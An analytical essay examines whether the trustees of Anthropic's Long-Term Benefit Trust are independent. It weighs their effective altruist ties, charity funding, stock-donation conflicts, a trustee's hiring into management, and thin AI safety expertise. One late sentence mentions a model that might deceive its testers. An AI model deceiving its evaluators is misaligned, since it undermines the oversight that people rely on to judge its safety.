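Investors without votes can also pressure a company through its finances. Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked TIME what would happen if Anthropic ran short of money and had to accept a large technology company's terms. Anthropic was not short of cash by late 2026, when Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand, against roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. But Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the trustees' directors wanted to delay a profitable model for several months, they might have to explain how Anthropic would manage without some of that money.

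## Whether trustees with effective altruist ties are independent

Anthropic calls the Trust an independent body, but trustees can be independent of some people and not others. They might depend on Anthropic's investors, on its managers, or on the friends, colleagues and donors they share with its founders.

The Trust's rules do much more to separate trustees from investors than from management. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic wrote that trustees are independent of both, explaining that they own no stock, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee without stock doesn't get richer when the share price rises, but can still defer to the chief executive.

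Other rules give trustees some protection from management. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Dario Amodei can't replace them. But they consult the company before appointing anyone, and Morley and colleagues described the lawyers' aim as "a degree of independence" combined with a close working relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic's S-1 says the Trust "is intended to operate as" an independent body, which doesn't guarantee that it will.

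Anthropic's announcements mention no rule about effective altruist ties between trustees and founders. Nothing in them would prevent a trustee from being an old friend of a founder, or from running a charity and hoping the founders will donate to it.

### The founding trustees' ties

| Founding trustee | Left the Trust | Main tie to effective altruism | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | December 2023 | Ran a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
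| Paul Christiano | April 2024 | Advised Open Philanthropy | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | January 2026 | Runs a charity that GiveWell funds | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | January 2026 | Ran effective altruism organizations | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Still chair | Former managing director of GiveWell | – |

Robinson had the closest ties to effective altruism. He ran Effective Ventures US when he joined the Trust and then became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organizes the movement's main conferences. Shah had held a senior post at GiveWell and spoken at several of those conferences. While he was a trustee, however, he worked for a global health organization outside the movement.

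Bahl's tie to effective altruism was mainly financial. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) listed her as a link between the company and the movement because GiveWell had long funded her charity, Evidence Action. A commenter objected that Bahl had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed, and that a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic. The commenter then conceded that the link was stronger than it had first seemed, because the movement's funders had apparently been the charity's main source of money for years. Someone in Bahl's position might depend on the movement's money without sharing any of its views about AI.

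Christiano knew the founders personally. According to burner2, Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, when he and Amodei were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Matheny's ties were again mostly through funding. Before RAND, he was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started with a large Open Philanthropy grant.

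Matheny left the Trust after a few months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for resigning from Anthropic's board. Both were concerned that a role at Anthropic would compromise their work elsewhere. Critics of the Trust worry instead that trustees' outside ties weaken their oversight of Anthropic.

For about 14 months after Christiano left, Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees. Each had worked for an effective altruism organization or ran a charity funded by one. Yet they didn't fill Anthropic's board with people from the movement. Shah later credited Bahl and Robinson with helping to appoint two technology executives, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings.

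When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic (2026) said only that they had "concluded their terms." Terms last one year and both had served for more than two years, so the end of a term does little to explain why they left. Either they chose not to continue or the other trustees chose not to re-elect them.

The newer trustees came from outside effective altruism. Richard Fontaine, who joined in June 2025, is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a defense and foreign policy think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar followed in January 2026, Bernanke in July and Christopher Stubbs in October. By the time Anthropic went public, Shah was the only founding trustee left.

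### The argument from shared networks

The case against the trustees' independence is that they may one day have to oppose Anthropic's founders, and people from the founders' own circle seem less likely to do that. Anthropic's say in choosing new trustees may also keep out people who would oppose the founders. Different critics have made parts of this argument, and combining them is partly an inference.

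The strongest reason to think trustees might need to oppose the founders is that the founders run the company. In November 2025 a critic on LessWrong wrote that people familiar with the leadership's thinking had described its written safety commitments as irrelevant to its decisions. If that is true, publishing better rules wouldn't help much, and someone would have to confront the leaders. However, the critic's sources were anonymous, and a commenter complained that the post made it hard to tell evidence from inference.

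A LessWrong user who defended the Trust saw its purpose differently, as a legally binding safeguard for a time when more money is at stake and other people may be in charge. This user trusted Anthropic's current leaders. If the Trust is mainly meant to restrain investors and future managers, it doesn't matter much that trustees get along with the present founders.

That defense weakened when Anthropic went public, because the founders' voting majority already lets them outvote outside investors on ordinary stockholder matters. As long as the founders stay united, the Trust can be most useful as a check on them.

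Trustees from the founders' circle might not provide an independent check on the company, because friends and allies may accept informal assurances. The LessWrong critic reported that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, left talks with Dario Amodei believing that the company was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced that frontier. Some employees said there had never been an explicit commitment, and Moskovitz may have misunderstood. Another LessWrong writer advised distrusting the feeling of having been reassured, which might be especially hard for trustees who have known the founders for years.

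On the other hand, social ties don't determine what someone will do, and some of Anthropic's fiercest critics are effective altruists. Karnofsky has acknowledged that his marriage to Daniela Amodei creates a conflict of interest, but has objected to people inferring his position on particular questions from it. Some of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman also had links to the movement, although people still dispute whether those links influenced the decision.

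Shared beliefs might make trustees more independent of investors. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people has a strong reason to accept a lower share price in exchange for more testing. A trustee with no particular view about catastrophic risk might be quicker to agree that a delay is too expensive.

But a trustee who shares the founders' concern about catastrophe could be easier for them to persuade. In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic argued that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. If the founders wanted to release a risky model to keep up with less careful competitors, they could argue that the release serves safety. A safety-minded trustee might find that more persuasive than an investor's appeal to profit.

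Outsiders can't see whether any trustee has resisted such an argument in private. In a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Ozzie Gooen argued that few boards are very effective and that this is often hard to judge from outside, so people should expect mediocre oversight until they see a lot of evidence of something better. This is a reasonable starting assumption for any board, whether or not its members are effective altruists.

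Anthropic's role in choosing new trustees raises a separate problem. When Fontaine was appointed, Anthropic quoted him as saying that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had "made clear that Anthropic takes these challenges seriously." The Amodeis are the two executives he would most need to oversee, and a candidate who came away unconvinced might never have joined. Consultation could therefore filter out skeptics even if the company never formally objected to anyone. According to loops, the Trust Agreement may also contain further rules about choosing trustees.

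The best reply is that consulting Anthropic doesn't give it a veto, and that it would be odd to join an oversight body without meeting the people who run the company. Consultation also hasn't limited the Trust to people close to the founders, since all four trustees appointed since 2025 came from outside effective altruism organizations. Consultation may explain why no outspoken critic of Anthropic has become a trustee, but it doesn't explain the first trustees' ties to effective altruism, because Anthropic's board chose them directly.

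### Donations of Anthropic stock

Trustees can't own Anthropic stock, but they may run charities that benefit when shareholders give theirs away. According to burner2, Anthropic's co-founders have apparently pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Some employees also plan to give away large sums, and effective altruism charities are likely to receive part of the money.

A commenter on the same post argued that this creates a conflict of interest for the whole movement, because effective altruists may treat a company leniently if they believe their allies hold vast wealth in it and hope those allies will spend that wealth on the movement's causes. Another commenter estimated that effective altruists' equity in Anthropic might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more, at a time when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion. By May 2026, Kahn reported, the company was worth $965 billion,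 nearly 16 times as much.

Neither commenter applied the point to individual trustees, but it could easily apply to them too. Suppose Anthropic's founders and staff plan to donate stock worth $100 billion, and a trustee's charity can expect 0.1% of it, or $100 million. If the trustees push for a delay that permanently lowers the share price by 20%, the charity can expect $20 million less. The trustee loses no personal wealth but may have to close programs or lay off staff. The charity could lose even more if the donors resented the trustee's role in the delay.

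An EA Forum writer made a similar argument about AI safety groups that rely on money from Anthropic's staff, comparing them to a research institute that depends on funding from a company whose drugs it evaluates. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest, the arrangement makes it harder to report that a drug doesn't work. This can happen without any threats, because groups that donors like will grow faster.

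There are good replies to the worry that trustees will go easy on Anthropic because its staff may donate to their organizations. A pledge to give money away is not a promise to any particular charity. Anthropic's staff have varied opinions, and some might be happy to fund a charity whose leader had stood up to the company. The sums that reach a trustee's organization may also be small or purely hypothetical. A trustee who cares about helping people should care more about preventing a catastrophe than about their organization's budget, although people with conflicts of interest tend to be good at persuading themselves that their interests and duties don't clash.

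The concern was most serious while Bahl and Robinson were trustees, because both ran organizations that relied on effective altruist donors. It now applies mainly to Shah, because GiveWell has also directed grants to his organization, the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund could raise similar doubts about trustees without effective altruist ties. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into the fund, which Kahn described as separate from the Trust. Those shares would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. The fund plans to donate to philanthropic organizations, and several trustees work for nonprofits. There is no evidence that the fund has favored any of these nonprofits, but Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by barring donations to them.

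### Robinson's two jobs

Robinson's time as a trustee is the clearest test of the shared-network argument. The Centre for Effective Altruism had reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose employees attended its conferences and might become major donors to the movement. It also had to deal with people who wanted to break with the company, including an EA Forum commenter who called for effective altruism organizations to stop welcoming Anthropic at the movement's conferences. Robinson ran the Centre, which would have had to decide on such a ban, while serving on the trust that oversaw Anthropic.

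This was a conflict even if he did nothing improper. Banning Anthropic would have meant publicly shunning a company he was helping to govern, while continuing to welcome it could have looked like favoritism.

Some evidence supports Robinson's independence. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, where users published harsh criticism of Anthropic throughout his time as a trustee. He has also publicly criticized decisions that he thought reflected badly on philanthropy. He objected when someone who had recently been in prison for financial crimes got a role with influence over money, writing that trust "has to be earned, not simply extended." But opposing a person convicted of fraud is much easier than opposing the leaders of Anthropic, one of the movement's most promising sources of money.

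When Robinson left, he said he was grateful that Anthropic "remains in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission." Bahl also praised the leadership, and neither gave a public warning on leaving. Farewell announcements are usually complimentary, so this praise is weak evidence that either was too deferential.

### Cuéllar's move to management

Cuéllar had no comparable post in effective altruism. He had been a judge, run a foreign policy think tank and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large charitable funder. A critic whose only concern was trustees' ties to the founders' social circle would have considered him a clear improvement.

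Anthropic hired Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer seven months after he became a trustee. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that he would answer to Daniela Amodei. He gave up two Stanford posts for the job, one of which he had started only the month before, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief* reports that he also stepped down from the Trust to take the job.

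In its defense, Anthropic didn't let him keep his seat when he took the job, and his knowledge of the Trust may help him explain its concerns to management. Companies often hire people who have advised them, and he may simply have been the best candidate.

The timing is still a problem. Anthropic announced the job on August 4, and Cuéllar left the Trust that month, so while still a trustee he almost certainly discussed, at least briefly, working under an executive he was supposed to help oversee. During his term, the trustees elected two directors, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Nobody has produced evidence that the prospect of a job affected those choices, and the discussions' start date is not public.

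The effect on other trustees may matter more. They now know that the company might offer them a senior job, and a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to avoid antagonizing management. The ban on owning stock doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover what trustees might later earn at the company. Governments often deal with the same problem by making officials wait before they join a company they regulated, but Cuéllar went straight from the Trust to Anthropic.

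Cuéllar's case suggests that critics who focus on effective altruism may be looking for conflicts too narrowly. His conflict arose after his appointment, so a search of his background would not have revealed it, whereas Robinson's ties were visible from the start and people could take them into account.

### Public standing and safety expertise

Some critics instead complain that the Trust has lost the people who best understood the dangers of AI. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter worried that neither the Trust nor the board had any AI safety expertise from outside the company. Mowshowitz later similarly concluded that the Trust is not an AI safety body.

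Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. But Anthropic did not mention AI safety when it described the trustees' collective experience three months earlier, when Bernanke joined. It listed global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The Trust has not had a technical AI safety researcher since Christiano left in April 2024.

Cuéllar had at least worked closely on AI policy, as a leader of California's working group on frontier AI models. His seat was still vacant in October, when Stubbs filled the other open seat and added scientific training to the Trust. Kahn reported that Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, advises the US government on defense technology, and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI. Stubbs should be able to judge whether evidence supports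 a conclusion, which is useful for reading a safety report, but that skill doesn't include knowing how a model might deceive its testers.

One answer is that trustees choose directors and don't test models. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis and may be better than a machine learning researcher at recognizing a director who will stay calm under pressure. Famous trustees may also find it easier to say no to Anthropic. Bernanke, who has a Nobel Prize, doesn't need its approval to find his next job, but a young safety researcher might.

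Trustees with no ties to Anthropic's founders can still depend on them for information. Trustees who can't evaluate technical evidence have to rely on someone who can, and the people who know most about Claude work for Anthropic. If management reports that a new model's safeguards are adequate, a trustee with a technical background, like Christiano, might notice that the tests were too easy, while a trustee without one might have to ask management whether they were.

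It may be hard to find trustees who avoid both problems. AI safety is a small field, and many of its experts have worked at an AI company, taken money from effective altruist funders or befriended people who have. Anthropic could look for a technical expert who has openly criticized it, but such a person would still have to get through the consultation with its leaders.
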